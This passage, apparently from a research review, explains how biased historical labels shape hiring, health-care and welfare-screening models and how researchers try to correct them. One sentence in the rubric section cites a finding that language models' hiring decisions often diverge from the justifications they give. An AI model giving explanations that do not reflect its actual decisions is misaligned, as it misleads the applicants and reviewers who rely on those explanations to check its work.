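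What the model learns also depends on the kind of prejudice. Rambachan and Roth assume a manager who judges both groups equally well but demands more from one of them. Their result still holds when the manager makes random errors of judgement, under certain conditions on how the errors are distributed, but they note that it could change if the manager relies on stereotypes or judges one group less accurately. Suppose the manager pays little attention to applicants from B and hires a third of them at random. If 60% of those hires succeed, against 70% of hires from A, the model predicts more success for applicants from A. Some evidence of such inattention comes from a study in Eastern Europe, which found that hiring managers paid less attention to résumés with Roma-sounding names.

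Finally, the manager must know something useful that the database lacks. If interviews revealed nothing about ability, hires from both groups would succeed at the average rate of 60%, no matter how unequal the hiring bars were. A model trained on performance would then neither reproduce the prejudice nor reverse it.

### When inconsistent recruiters help a model

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, makes the opposite assumption about what recruiters know, treating their unrecorded impressions as pure noise, such as a mood that changes with the weather. In Rambachan and Roth's theorem, a model trained on a label that counts everyone who was not interviewed as a failure inherits prejudice. Cowgill finds that, under his assumption, a model trained on the same kind of label can still improve on the recruiters' decisions.

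Suppose a recruiter repeatedly chooses one of two candidates to interview. The stronger type passes 80% of interviews and the weaker type 40%, but the recruiter prefers the weaker type and picks the stronger only 40% of the time. In the records, the stronger type is "interviewed and passed" in 0.40 × 0.80 = 32% of cases, and the weaker type in 0.60 × 0.40 = 24%. A model trained on these records always picks the stronger type. If the recruiter had favored the weaker type more consistently, picking the stronger only 25% of the time, the figures would be 20% and 30%, and the model would never pick the stronger type.

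The two results are compatible, because more prejudice lowers the stronger type's score, as the theorem requires, but that score may still be the higher of the two. If it is, a model will consistently favour the stronger type even when the lead is small, just as the cut-off in the previous section turned a small deficit into near-total exclusion. The prejudice still affects the scores, since 32 to 24 understates an advantage that is really two to one. Cowgill also shows that sufficiently biased marking of the interviews can prevent any correction, however inconsistent the recruiters are.

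Inconsistent decisions are hard to predict, so a model trained on them will fit its data poorly. If his argument is right, engineers who choose projects by goodness of fit will therefore avoid the cases in which a model could correct the most prejudice.

Cowgill tried such a model at a large company hiring software engineers. The company trained it on four years of applications to predict who would receive an offer. The model then scored about 40,000 new applicants and flagged roughly 800 whose estimated chance of an offer was at least 10%. A coin toss decided which of the 800 got an automatic interview and which went through the usual screening. Interviewers did not know about the experiment. Candidates chosen by the model were 14% more likely to pass and receive an offer, and 18% more likely to accept one. The gains came from people whom recruiters had judged inconsistently, such as graduates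 of less prestigious colleges and applicants without a referral. The model also increased the hiring of women and racial minorities.

The random assignment makes this stronger evidence than most studies in the field offer. But the 2020 paper is a draft with placeholders for some results, and it covers one job at one company.

### Li, Raymond and Bergman's hiring data

In another study, a model trained on a seemingly better label had the opposite effect on minorities. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, obtained 88,666 applications submitted to a Fortune 500 company between January 2016 and April 2019, for jobs in fields such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters read the applications and rejected 95% of them, and about 10% of interviews led to a hire. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants but under 5% of hires.

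The researchers wanted to predict whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed, so they trained only on people the company had interviewed. They chose not to predict the recruiters' choices or count uninterviewed applicants as failures because, they write, either label confuses a recruiter's decision with the quality of that decision. They cite Rambachan and Roth's work on the resulting bias.

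Their supervised-learning model was a LASSO, a regression that drops features with little predictive value. The researchers trained it on the 2,617 people interviewed in 2016 and 2017, then used it to rank the applicants of 2018 and 2019. After every 100 applicants, they added new outcomes and refitted it.

The alternative added a reward for uncertainty. Statisticians call this type of problem a contextual bandit, after a gambler who must try unfamiliar slot machines to find out which pay best. The algorithm scores an applicant with features x as

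score = predicted chance of hire + 1.96 × √[(x − x̄)′ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)]

Here x̄ is the average set of features, and V measures how much the features vary in the training data. The square root is large for people whose combination of features is rare among the company's past interviewees. Suppose two applicants each have a predicted chance of 10%. One resembles hundreds of past interviewees and gets a bonus of 2 percentage points, while the other resembles few and gets 8. Their scores are 12% and 18%, so the algorithm selects the less familiar applicant for an interview first. It then uses the result to update its prediction, and the bonus for similar people shrinks.

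Both algorithms had to choose the same number of people as the recruiters did. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 9.4% of the recruiters' interviewees, 4.2% of those chosen by supervised learning and 24.3% of those chosen by the exploring algorithm. The share of women rose from 34% with the recruiters to 41% with supervised learning and 38% with exploration.

### Estimating outcomes for people nobody interviewed

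Demographic shares are easy to compute because every applicant's group is on file. Judging whether the algorithms chose well is harder because many of the applicants they picked were never interviewed. Li and colleagues approached this problem in three ways.

They began with people the company did interview. They trained a separate model to imitate whom recruiters chose, then compared the top half of the interviewees under each ranking. Among people whom only the supervised-learning model put in its top half, 17% got the job, against 7% of those whom only the imitation of the recruiters put there. For the exploring algorithm, the figures were 17% and 6%. But recruiters might have been useful earlier, by rejecting hopeless applicants, and a comparison limited to interviewees would not show that.

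The next method estimates results for the full pool by giving extra weight to interviewees who resemble the algorithm's choices but whom recruiters seldom picked. The estimated hiring yield (the share of interviewees who are hired) was 10% for recruiters, 32% for supervised learning and 27% for exploration. The method works only if recruiters don't use relevant information that the researchers lack. That is plausible here, because recruiters never met the applicants and generally did not see cover letters or the formatting of résumés. However, they did see the exact university, which the researchers had reduced to a category.

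The third method checks that assumption using the company's random assignment of applications to recruiters, some of whom were much more lenient than others. If strict recruiters could spot talent not captured in the data, the few applicants they advanced should have done better in interviews, but they did not. This supports the yield estimates and also suggests that one of the conditions for bias reversal was absent at this company.

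Comparing lenient and strict recruiters also shows what happens to borderline applicants, who get an interview only if they draw a lenient recruiter. Among these applicants, the company hired 8.5% of those with high supervised-learning scores and 5.6% of those with low ones. For the exploring algorithm, the figures were 8.5% and 6.3%. Given the standard errors, chance could explain either gap, so this evidence supports the algorithms less strongly than the reweighted yields do. The racial pattern under supervised learning is clearer, with Black and Hispanic people making up 4.5% of borderline applicants with high scores and 13.9% of those with low scores.

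### Why supervised learning chose fewer minority applicants

The small number of Black and Hispanic hires probably contributed. About 0.6% of all applicants were hired, and under 5% of those hires were Black or Hispanic, so the entire dataset contains fewer than 30 such hires. The model had little chance to learn which Black and Hispanic candidates do well.

The label may also have contributed, because a hire requires managers to make an offer, and prejudice could affect that decision. Applicants also have to accept, and Black and Hispanic candidates might have declined more offers. Li and colleagues tested a version that predicted only offers. The Black and Hispanic share of its choices fell below 2%, so declined offers probably don't explain the result. The data can't separate the effect of managers' prejudice from that of real differences in how candidates performed at interview.

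The same doubt applies to the hiring yields, because each yield counts decisions by the company's own managers. A yield of 32% means that the model was good at finding people those managers would hire. Li and colleagues describe their results as a test of whether algorithms can improve the firm's decisions by its own standards. Performance ratings might have been a better measure, but only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training period had them. In a small sample of hires with ratings, people whom recruiters were more likely to choose were less likely to get the top rating. The algorithms' scores had a positive or negligible relationship with getting that rating.

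Exploration depends on managers in the same way. If they turned down good Black candidates out of prejudice, the algorithm would record those candidates as failures, lower its predictions for similar people and eventually stop choosing them. The Black and Hispanic share of its choices showed no clear decline during the 16 months of the analysis, but that may have been too little time for the effect to appear, since the researchers saw no evidence that either algorithm learned during that period.

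The result also depended on which features the algorithm used. Without race, ethnicity and gender, the Black and Hispanic share of the exploring algorithm's selections fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure, while the Asian share rose from 43% to 63%. Asian applicants had received smaller exploration bonuses because they were common in the applicant pool. With race removed, their bonuses rose because their educational and work histories were more unusual by comparison.

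The study is a reconstruction from old records, so its algorithms did not decide who was interviewed. But it shows that a company using supervised learning can avoid the two labels that directly reflect recruiters' prejudice, more than triple its estimated yield, and still interview fewer than half as many Black and Hispanic applicants.

### Health cost as a stand-in for health need

The best-known case of a badly chosen label comes from American health care, where hospitals and insurers use commercial software to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one such product, which affects millions of patients. It predicted how much a patient's care would cost, on the reasonable assumption that sicker people cost more to treat.

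Cost is a convenient label because every insured patient has a figure, recorded to the dollar. But access to care is unequal, and health systems spent an average of $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, according to Healthcare Dive. A model could therefore predict every patient's cost perfectly and still rank Black patients too low relative to their need for help.

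Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their medical records. Among patients the software classed as very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients with similar scores (Scientific American, *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*). A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to qualify for extra help. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving that help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

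These figures come from one large teaching hospital, and the researchers warned that the figures may not apply elsewhere (*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, 2026). But the manufacturer found the same bias in a national dataset of more than 3.5 million patients (*How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, Chicago Booth). The manufacturer and the researchers then changed the label, as the next section describes.

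Similarly, an employer that wants productive staff may have records of salary, promotion or length of service. These are easy to measure accurately, but each depends partly on how the company treated the person. If someone left after a year because of a hostile supervisor, a model trained on length of service would give lower scores to applicants who resemble that person.

### When a model produces its own training data

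Once a company uses a model to choose people, those choices determine the next set of records. In the health case, the software directed extra care towards people who already used a lot of care. Extra care costs money, and the model had learned to predict cost. PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* reports that the researchers thought this probably widened the existing disparity.

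How such a feedback loop develops depends on the label. In the example of the manager's 600 applicants with identical résumés, suppose the company replaces the manager with a model. Each year, 300 new people apply from each group, the company hires everyone from the group with the higher score, and it refits the model on all records to date.

If the label is "hired", the model initially scores group A at 67% and group B at 33%. The company then hires all 300 new applicants from A and none from B, which moves the scores to 83% and 17%. A year later they are 89% and 11%, and most of the data favoring A now comes from the model's own decisions. If the label is "hired and successful", the gap also grows in the first year, with A rising from 47% to 53% and B falling from 27% to 13%.

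The result is different when the outcome is success among hires. B starts ahead by 80% to 70%, so the company hires all 300 new applicants from B, including the weaker ones the manager would have rejected. Only 180 succeed, and B's overall rate drops to 65%. The next year the company switches to A, with the same result, and A's rate drops to 64%. Both rates move towards the true rate of 60%. The effect of the manager's prejudice on the data gradually shrinks, because the company keeps testing whichever group it overrates.

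A company that always hires from the group with the higher rate never tests a group that it underrates. Suppose biased ratings, or bad luck with a handful of early hires, had given B a starting rate of 50%. The company would hire from A every year. A's rate would fall towards 60% but stay above B's, so the company would never hire anyone from B and B's score would never change. A few hires from B each year, with fair ratings, would be enough to reveal the mistake. This argument for exploration doesn't depend on any preference for diversity.

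Li and colleagues simulated a version of this problem by altering the data so that the quality of Black applicants rose steadily during 2018, until every one of them would have been hired if interviewed. The exploring algorithm soon detected the improvement and ended up choosing Black applicants almost exclusively. Supervised learning made the same shift much more slowly, because it selected so few Black applicants for interviews that it had little data on the improvement. In other simulations, where the quality of applicants from a minority group fell, the exploring algorithm chose far fewer of them.

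Even the slower model had the advantage of regular updates, whereas companies commonly train a model once and keep using it, according to Li and colleagues. Never updating a model prevents its decisions from being amplified through new training data, but it also prevents new data from correcting the model where it has underrated people.

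## Correcting a model trained on biased records

An employer's past records are often its best evidence about who does well, so it has good reason to try repairing a biased model before abandoning it. Cowgill's model and those of Li and colleagues learned from company files and appeared to find better candidates than the recruiters did. A list of written criteria might have missed the patterns they used. If an employer knew exactly how prejudice had entered its records, it could remove the prejudice and keep the other information. This provably works in some circumstances, but every repair relies on an assumption about the label a fair process would have recorded.

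### Constraints during training

Suppose 100 applicants come from group A and 100 from group B, 50 in each group are qualified, and the application form shows who is qualified. Recruiters called back all 50 qualified applicants in group A but only 20 of the 50 in group B, chosen at random. A model that can use group membership makes the fewest mistakes on these records by accepting the 50 qualified applicants in A and rejecting everyone in B. That produces 20 recorded mistakes, while the right model, which accepts all 100 qualified applicants, produces 30.

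A data scientist can rule out the biased model by adding a constraint called equal opportunity, which requires the model to accept the same share of each group's recorded callbacks. The biased model fails because it accepts all of A's and none of B's. A model that rejects everyone would pass, but it would make 70 mistakes against the records. The right model passes with 30, and no permitted model makes fewer. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) proves a general version of this result. If the records randomly label some of one group's qualified members as unqualified, then under certain conditions training with this constraint finds the model that is most accurate on the true labels.

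Equalized odds, a different constraint, can rule out the right model because it also requires equal false positive rates, the shares of recorded rejections that the model accepts. For the right model this rate is 0% in group A and 37.5% in group B, because 30 of B's 80 recorded rejections are qualified people. The model therefore fails the test only because the records are biased. *Recovering from Biased Data* also describes demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates, as inadequate for this kind of bias, although parity would allow the right model in an example this simple.

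To enforce a constraint, engineers usually convert it into a penalty and minimise

training error + λ × (gap between the groups)

The algorithm adjusts the model's weights to reduce this total, raises λ if the gap is still too large, and repeats. Jiang and Nachum (2019) explain in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* that this is difficult in practice because acceptance is a yes-or-no decision, so a small change in the weights often leaves the gap unchanged and gives the algorithm no direction to follow. Engineers substitute a smoother approximation, but training can still be unstable.

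The proof also assumes that the recruiters' unfair rejections are random within group B. Suppose B is women, and the recruiters called back the 20 without children and rejected the 30 mothers. A model could then accept every childless woman, reject every mother and still satisfy equal opportunity perfectly, because the recorded callbacks include no mothers.

### Resampling and reweighting

Changing the data before training is simpler. Resampling to equalise base rates means deleting randomly chosen rejections from the disadvantaged group until both groups have the same callback rate. In the example with random rejections, deleting 60 of B's 80 leaves 20 callbacks and 20 rejections, matching A's 50% rate. Only seven or eight of the remaining rejections would be of qualified people, so a model trained on this data would accept B's qualified applicants.

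Reweighting keeps every record but makes some count more. Giving each of B's 20 callbacks a weight of four would also equalise the rates. *Recovering from Biased Data* proves that reweighting also recovers the best model under the paper's assumptions.

Jiang and Nachum derive the weights from an explicit theory of how the bias arose. They assume that recruiters tried to be accurate, so that the recorded decisions are as close to the true labels as a given amount of bias allows. (They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.) For a single constraint, this implies

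P_true(y | x) ∝ P_recorded(y | x) × e^(λ·c(x, y))

where y is 1 for a callback and 0 for a rejection. If the aim is equal selection rates for two groups of the same size, c is +1 for a callback in group B, −1 for a callback in group A and 0 for any rejection. The unknown λ measures the strength of the bias. The algorithm finds it in a loop:

1. Train a model and measure the gap in selection rates.
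2. Raise λ if the model selects too few people from B, or lower it if it selects too many.
3. Recalculate the weight of every record from the new λ.
4. Retrain the model and return to the first step.

In the earlier case of 500 qualified applicants per group, recruiters called back 300 from A and 200 from B. The loop would settle where e^λ = 1.5. Each callback in B then has a weight of 0.6 and each rejection 0.4, while in A each callback has a weight of 0.4 and each rejection 0.6. B's weighted callbacks total 200 × 0.6 = 120, and its weighted rejections total 300 × 0.4 = 120. A's totals are also 120 and 120, so both groups have a weighted callback rate of 50%.

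Jiang and Nachum prove that training on the weighted records is equivalent to training on the true labels, with a slightly different mix of applicants. They also see a legal advantage in reweighting, because a court might regard changing the labels as training on falsified data.

The theorem gives the right correction only if its assumptions about the recruiters' bias are right. If the recruiters had treated A correctly and marked down only B, the true rate would be 60% in both groups, not 50%. That difference matters little to an employer that only ranks applicants. A more serious problem is that the formula multiplies the odds of a callback by the same factor for everyone in B. If the recruiters mainly penalised mothers, it corrects too little for mothers and too much for other women. *Don't let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back* (Salem, Desai and Gupta, 2022) objects to a similar assumption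 in other models of bias, that evaluations rank people correctly within each group and are wrong only in comparisons between groups. It questions, for example, whether Chinese, Indian and Filipino applicants all face the same amount of bias.

The version with equal selection rates also assumes that the groups are equally qualified on average. An employer could aim for equal opportunity instead, but the formula for c then contains the true label, which the employer doesn't have.

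### Removing signs of group membership

Another approach keeps the labels unchanged and tries to remove the information that lets the model distinguish the groups. If recruiters penalised people only for their group, a model without that information cannot reproduce the penalty. The approach also requires that the remaining information predict the unbiased label, which the records lack. It does not correct for recruiters who penalised something else, such as a career break.

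Peña and colleagues tried two versions on their synthetic résumés with the planted penalty for women. In one, they trained the network on the biased scores, identified the words that most affected its predictions, and masked those that seemed to signal gender, along with all names. They then retrained it on the same biased scores. Women's share of the top 500 rose from 31% to 49% with BERT and from 33% to 51% with RoBERTa. The shortlists also included more deserving candidates, though slightly fewer than after training on fair scores.

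The other version, adversarial training, acts on the network's internal representation of each candidate. A second, smaller network predicts the candidate's gender from that representation. Training adjusts the main network's weights to make its score predictions better and the gender predictions worse. Women made up 46% of the shortlist with BERT and 45% with RoBERTa, though the researchers could still see separate clusters of men and women within each labour sector. With BERT, the method found 83% of deserving candidates, against 75% with masking and 78% for the network trained on fair scores. Both methods did well in this test partly because the planted penalty depended on gender alone.

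Longer documents are harder to clean. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, used 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy, including essays, transcripts and three letters of recommendation. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20. The researchers treated those scores as the truth, then raised men's scores and lowered women's by an average of b points, with b between 0 and 2.5. They converted the documents into embeddings and trained a regression on the altered scores, without gender as an input.

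To measure the result, they made male and female versions of each application by changing names, pronouns and similar cues. The average difference between the two predicted scores should be

gap = gap with unaltered labels + 2b × 0.91

The 0.91 is the average increase in the estimated probability that the applicant is a man when the cues change from female to male. If it were 0, the embeddings would contain no usable sign of gender, so the model would inherit none of the planted bias. At 0.91, the model inherits nearly all of that bias. With b at 2.5, almost no women remained among the top 20% of applicants.

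The researchers then replaced the gendered cues with neutral ones before making the embeddings. Given a randomly chosen man and woman, a classifier could still tell which was the woman 81% of the time. A screener trained on these redacted applications passes a name-swap test because removing the cues makes the male and female versions identical, but it can still learn the penalty from subtler differences in the text.

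Two other corrections created a different problem because they could penalise qualified women. Orthogonalisation removes whatever correlates with gender from the embeddings, which pushes the admitted class towards the applicants' mix of men and women. This penalises women if those who apply are better qualified on average than the men. Marginalisation scores the male and female versions of each application and averages the two. In this dataset the model had slightly favoured women even with unaltered labels. Isley and colleagues found no significant gender gap in the officers' own scores after accounting for qualifications, and they suspect the model was using gender as a proxy for relevant facts missing from the embeddings. Averaging removed the apparent bias and so lowered the scores of qualified women.

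The same mechanism could also explain why Amazon's résumé ranker penalised the word "women's". Even with fair labels, a model can learn to penalise that word if its inputs omit something that matters for the job and correlates with gender.

Replacing the embeddings gave the best results. The researchers worked with the admissions staff to define 396 relevant measures, and a language model from OpenAI's GPT-5 series scored every application on them. A regression trained on the biased labels then weighted the measures. Its predictions showed almost no gap between male and female versions, and the classes it selected were the most gender-balanced and highest-scoring at every level of planted bias. Adding the embeddings to the measures improved predictions of the biased labels but made predictions of the original scores worse.

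This comparison somewhat favours the 396 measures, because the admissions office that supplied them also supplied the scores treated as the truth. Biased labels can still distort the weights. When the planted bias rewarded applicants with degrees in economics, business or engineering, the quality of the admitted class fell as the reward grew, because the measures include degree subject. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports a similar limit on two real datasets. Its correction raised the impact ratio but did not reach parity, because features that indicate merit also carried information about group membership.

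### Testing a repaired model against biased labels

In the experiments with planted bias, researchers could check each repair against the original scores. Employers have no such scores to check against, so it is hard to tell whether a repair has worked, as Salem and colleagues point out.

In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues (2025) found a partial way around this using data from a correspondence study of age discrimination. Researchers in that study had sent 40,208 fictitious résumés to 13,371 openings for retail sales, administrative, cleaning and security jobs in 11 American cities. Employers called back 19% of applicants aged about 30 and 14% of those aged about 50 or 65. Because the résumés were designed to be comparable, the callback rates should have been equal if the process was fair. The data therefore show roughly how many decisions were unfair, though not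 which ones.

Sariola and colleagues trained models to predict the callbacks, as a firm automating its own screening might. They used a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and a neural network. Each model selected the top 16% of applicants, matching the overall callback rate in the data. They measured fairness as the false positive rate for younger applicants minus the rate for older ones, so a positive number means that undeserving younger applicants are selected at a higher rate than undeserving older ones.

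This measure depends heavily on the labels, as a small invented example in the paper shows. Suppose 20 younger applicants got callbacks only because of their age, and 20 older ones missed out because of theirs. The model selected 15 people from each of these groups. Correcting the 40 labels changes the rates, although the model selects exactly the same people as before:

| Labels | Age group | Labelled "no callback" | Of these, selected by the model | False positive rate |
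|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Younger | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Recorded | Older | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Repaired | Younger | 120 | 45 | 37.5% |
| Repaired | Older | 80 | 5 | 6.25% |

The disparity rises from 0.10 to 0.31. Part of this rise is a strange kind of unfairness, because the older group's rate falls only when 15 selections counted as errors turn out to be correct. The measure also leaves out false negatives, which here are the deserving older applicants the model rejects.

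To repair real labels, Sariola and colleagues had to guess which decisions turned on age. Their method, which borrows from medical statistics, has four steps:

1. Train a random forest to predict callbacks from the résumé and the applicant's age group.
2. For each applicant, predict the chance of a callback as a younger person and as an older one. The difference is the estimated effect of age on that applicant.
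3. Change one younger applicant's callback to a rejection, choosing the person with the largest estimated effect, and change one older applicant's rejection to a callback.
4. Repeat the swap until both groups have the same callback rate.

On the full dataset this would take about 400 swaps and change roughly 2% of the labels. The paper's reasoning implies that the older applicant in each swap should also be the one with the largest effect, but its printed algorithm picks the one with the smallest, and the paper gives no reason for this.

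The researchers compared this repair with resampling, which here meant deleting rejected older applicants from the training data. Resampling appeared to overcorrect the random forest, moving its disparity on the recorded labels from 0.038 to −0.031, a slight preference for older applicants. On repaired labels, however, the same model had a disparity of 0.042 against them. The neural network's disparity on repaired labels was 0.095, the "roughly 10%" in the paper's abstract. Resampling had equalised the callback rates, but the remaining records still included younger people called back because of their age and older people rejected because of theirs.

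Training on repaired labels reduced the random forest's disparity by 60%, from 0.042 to 0.017. When the researchers altered the data to double the original discrimination, the resampled model's disparity was −0.038 on the recorded labels and 0.133 on the repaired ones. The model trained on repaired labels had a disparity of 0.049.

These results are good evidence that recorded labels can hide discrimination, but weaker evidence that the label repair removes it. The same procedure produced both the training labels and the test labels, which gave the repaired model an advantage over the model it was compared with. The individual labels are estimates, and nobody can check whether a particular older applicant would have got a callback at 30. The models also predicted poorly, with an AUC just under 0.6 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), and the repair lowered that by about 1%. Sariola and colleagues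 used one dataset and did not compare their method with reweighting or adversarial training.

Few employers have randomised data of this kind. Their older and younger applicants differ in experience and skills, so equal callback rates are not necessarily fair. The researchers imitated this problem by deleting résumés until 90% of younger applicants but only 10% of older ones listed Spanish, a skill that employers valued. The resampled neural network then had a disparity of −0.11 on recorded labels and 0.27 on repaired ones. An auditor using the recorded labels would have concluded that the model discriminated against the young. Even the model trained on repaired labels began to favour younger applicants in this extreme case. An employer could create randomised data by sending fictitious applications to its own recruiters, but it would have to do so for each kind of job and each protected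 group.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested a reweighted model on real people. Its welfare department wanted software to decide which benefit applications deserved an investigation, which can involve bank statements and home visits. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find a larger share of cases with errors. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), developers trained the model, Smart Check, on the results of 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age.

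Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the model using code and aggregate results that the city provided. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The city admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation.

Developers first ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, and staff rechecked the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. The city chose to compare groups by the share of all their members who were wrongly flagged. By this measure, people without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The model also wrongly flagged men more often than women. Caseworkers,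 by contrast, wrongly flagged more women and Dutch nationals.

The developers then reweighted the training data. Among past cases labelled worthy of investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to everyone else, and they did the reverse among the remaining cases. In the next test, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants nearly disappeared. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the city's public description of the system, says the system treats groups more equally than staff do on almost all sensitive characteristics and is better at judging which applications to investigate.

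Reweighting widened other gaps. Full-time parents were already more likely than other honest applicants to be wrongly flagged, and this difference grew. The gap in the false discovery rate, the share of flagged people who had done nothing wrong, also grew. In the original model this rate was 40% for Dutch applicants and 33% for non-Dutch ones, even though non-Dutch applicants faced a higher risk of being wrongly flagged. When groups differ in how often their applications contain problems, reducing the gap in either the false discovery rate or the risk of a wrongful flag tends to increase the gap in the other. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, warned that correcting for nationality could also leave migrant women with a bias that nobody had looked for.

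In a live pilot in 2023, the model screened nearly 1,600 applications. It flagged more people than the old process and was no better at finding cases that deserved investigation. Both original biases had reversed: women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to a threshold that was too low for a population with far fewer problem cases than the training data. The city could have corrected that threshold. Lighthouse Reports has no simple explanation for the reversal, though chance may have contributed. If the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, the rate for women would be about 22% higher, and a gap that large would arise by chance roughly one time in seven. Staff also decided which flags were wrong, so any prejudice in their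 judgements would affect the model's measured bias.

The project's manager wanted about another year of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Caseworkers resumed the screening, although the city's own analysis had found their decisions biased against women and Dutch nationals. The Pulitzer Center reports that Amsterdam promised a study of that human bias and has postponed it several times.

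## Giving the model explicit criteria at query time

Amsterdam's developers had to use a label that the city admitted was subjective to work out what made a benefit application worth investigating. An organisation can instead ask people who know the work to agree on written criteria, and then have a language model compare each case with them. This way, penalties hidden in old records do not directly affect the score, which depends on whether the criteria are good and whether the model applies them as written.

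### From a job to a score

Suppose a company needs a payroll administrator. A careful version of the procedure has six steps:

1. The hiring manager and people who already do the job list its main tasks, such as running the monthly payroll and answering questions from staff about their pay.
2. They turn the tasks into a few criteria and give each one a weight, before anyone opens an application.
3. They define the evidence that earns each score. For running a payroll, 0 could mean no evidence, 1 that the applicant has handled part of a payroll or worked under supervision, and 2 that the applicant has run a complete monthly payroll alone for at least a year.
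4. The language model receives one résumé and one criterion. It copies out the passage that bears on the criterion, or reports that there is none, and then gives a score. The company repeats this for every criterion.
5. An ordinary computer program checks that each quoted passage really appears in the résumé, multiplies the scores by the weights and adds them up.
6. People review a sample of the results, including some rejected applicants, and rewrite any criterion that the model misapplies.

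Scoring one criterion at a time should stop a strong general impression from affecting every score, which psychologists call the halo effect in people. It also costs more, since 10,000 applicants and three criteria require 30,000 requests. The quotations give reviewers something to check, although a program that searches for the quoted words will catch invented passages but not misread ones. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) found in *Can AI Judge You?* that language models' hiring decisions often diverge from the justifications they give. Doing the arithmetic in code guarantees that the total follows from the scores.

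Commercial products already use parts of this procedure. Castleman and colleagues note that LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant evaluates candidates against qualifications the recruiter specifies, and that the recruiting platform Greenhouse scores applicants on required and "nice-to-have" qualifications.

*Using Large Language Models to Support High Volume Application Review* (2026) describes how an undergraduate research programme used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to score 1,200 personal statements against a rubric, a set of criteria with defined score levels. The model finished overnight, in about 4.6 hours of computing time, and one coordinator spent about four hours reviewing the sorted results. In earlier years, the programme had recruited and trained a team of graders. Scores became more consistent and easier for a person to verify when the rubric distinguished neighbouring levels by observable behaviour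 rather than by a general impression of quality. Staff had to revise the rubric repeatedly after seeing the model's output.

Revising criteria is risky if an employer keeps rewriting them until the candidates it already favors rank highest. Franglen did much the same thing at St George's when he adjusted his program until its results matched the selectors' gradings. Revising a criterion because reviewers disagree with the model about what a passage shows is safer than revising it because they dislike the ranking.

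A quicker approach is to ask the model for one overall verdict. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* uses a prompt that lists no job requirements and forbids any explanation. For models in the GPT-5 family, the researchers also switched off the hidden reasoning that can precede an answer. If a model used this way answers "no", the employer cannot tell whether it overlooked a qualification, misjudged it, or gave weight to something irrelevant.

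### Chosen weights and learned weights

If s₁, s₂ and so on are the scores for each criterion, and w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights, the total is

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

Apart from a constant, the simple outcome-trained model computes the same sum, but it learns its weights from past outcomes instead of having people choose them. If past recruiters turned away people with career gaps, and the data include those gaps, training will probably give gaps a negative weight, even though nobody decided that gaps matter. When people choose the weights, someone has to propose that penalty, and colleagues can ask for the reasons behind it.

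Some designs combine explicit criteria with training on historical outcomes. For example, Isley and colleagues used a regression on biased labels to set the weights for their 396 written measures.

Choosing weights by hand also gives up information. Cowgill's model found good engineers among applicants without a referral, but recruiters writing criteria might well have given a referral a large weight.

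A sum also lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, which is wrong for a requirement such as a nurse's registration. The program can check such requirements separately and add up the rest only for people who meet them.

Here is how one applicant for the payroll job might score:

| Criterion | Weight | Score (0–2) | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering pay queries | 2 | 2 | 4 |
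| Running a payroll | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Using spreadsheets | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | | 9 of 12 |

Now the manager adds a fourth criterion, "no recent career gap", with a weight of 2. Applicants score 2 if they have no gap and 0 if they do. This applicant spent last year caring for a baby. She still has 9 points, but the maximum is now 16, so her score falls from 75% to 56%. An otherwise identical applicant without a gap gets 13 of 16, or 81%.

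The new criterion affects the ranking more than you would expect from its weight. Even with full marks on the three original criteria, she would have only 12 points and would still rank below someone who has never run a complete payroll alone but has no gap.

The model in this example was not trained on past decisions, and it applied the criterion correctly. The discrimination comes from a sentence the manager wrote, since career gaps are a proxy for gender. Anyone who reads the criteria can see that sentence and object to it. Because the company has kept every applicant's score on each criterion, a program can also recalculate the totals without the disputed criterion and list the applicants whose ranking changes. Here both applicants return to 9 of 12. The owner of an outcome-trained model would have to find the proxies before it could try a similar correction.

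People can read a criterion without noticing its effect. A requirement for "five years' continuous experience" rejects the same mother without mentioning a gap. "Polished communication" is too vague for a reader to predict whom it will reject. The company's hiring history can also influence the criteria through the job analysis. If managers have mostly employed men from a few universities, and they describe their best employees, their list may include habits and hobbies that those men happened to share. Applicants who never see the criteria cannot object to them.

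### Evidence from human judges

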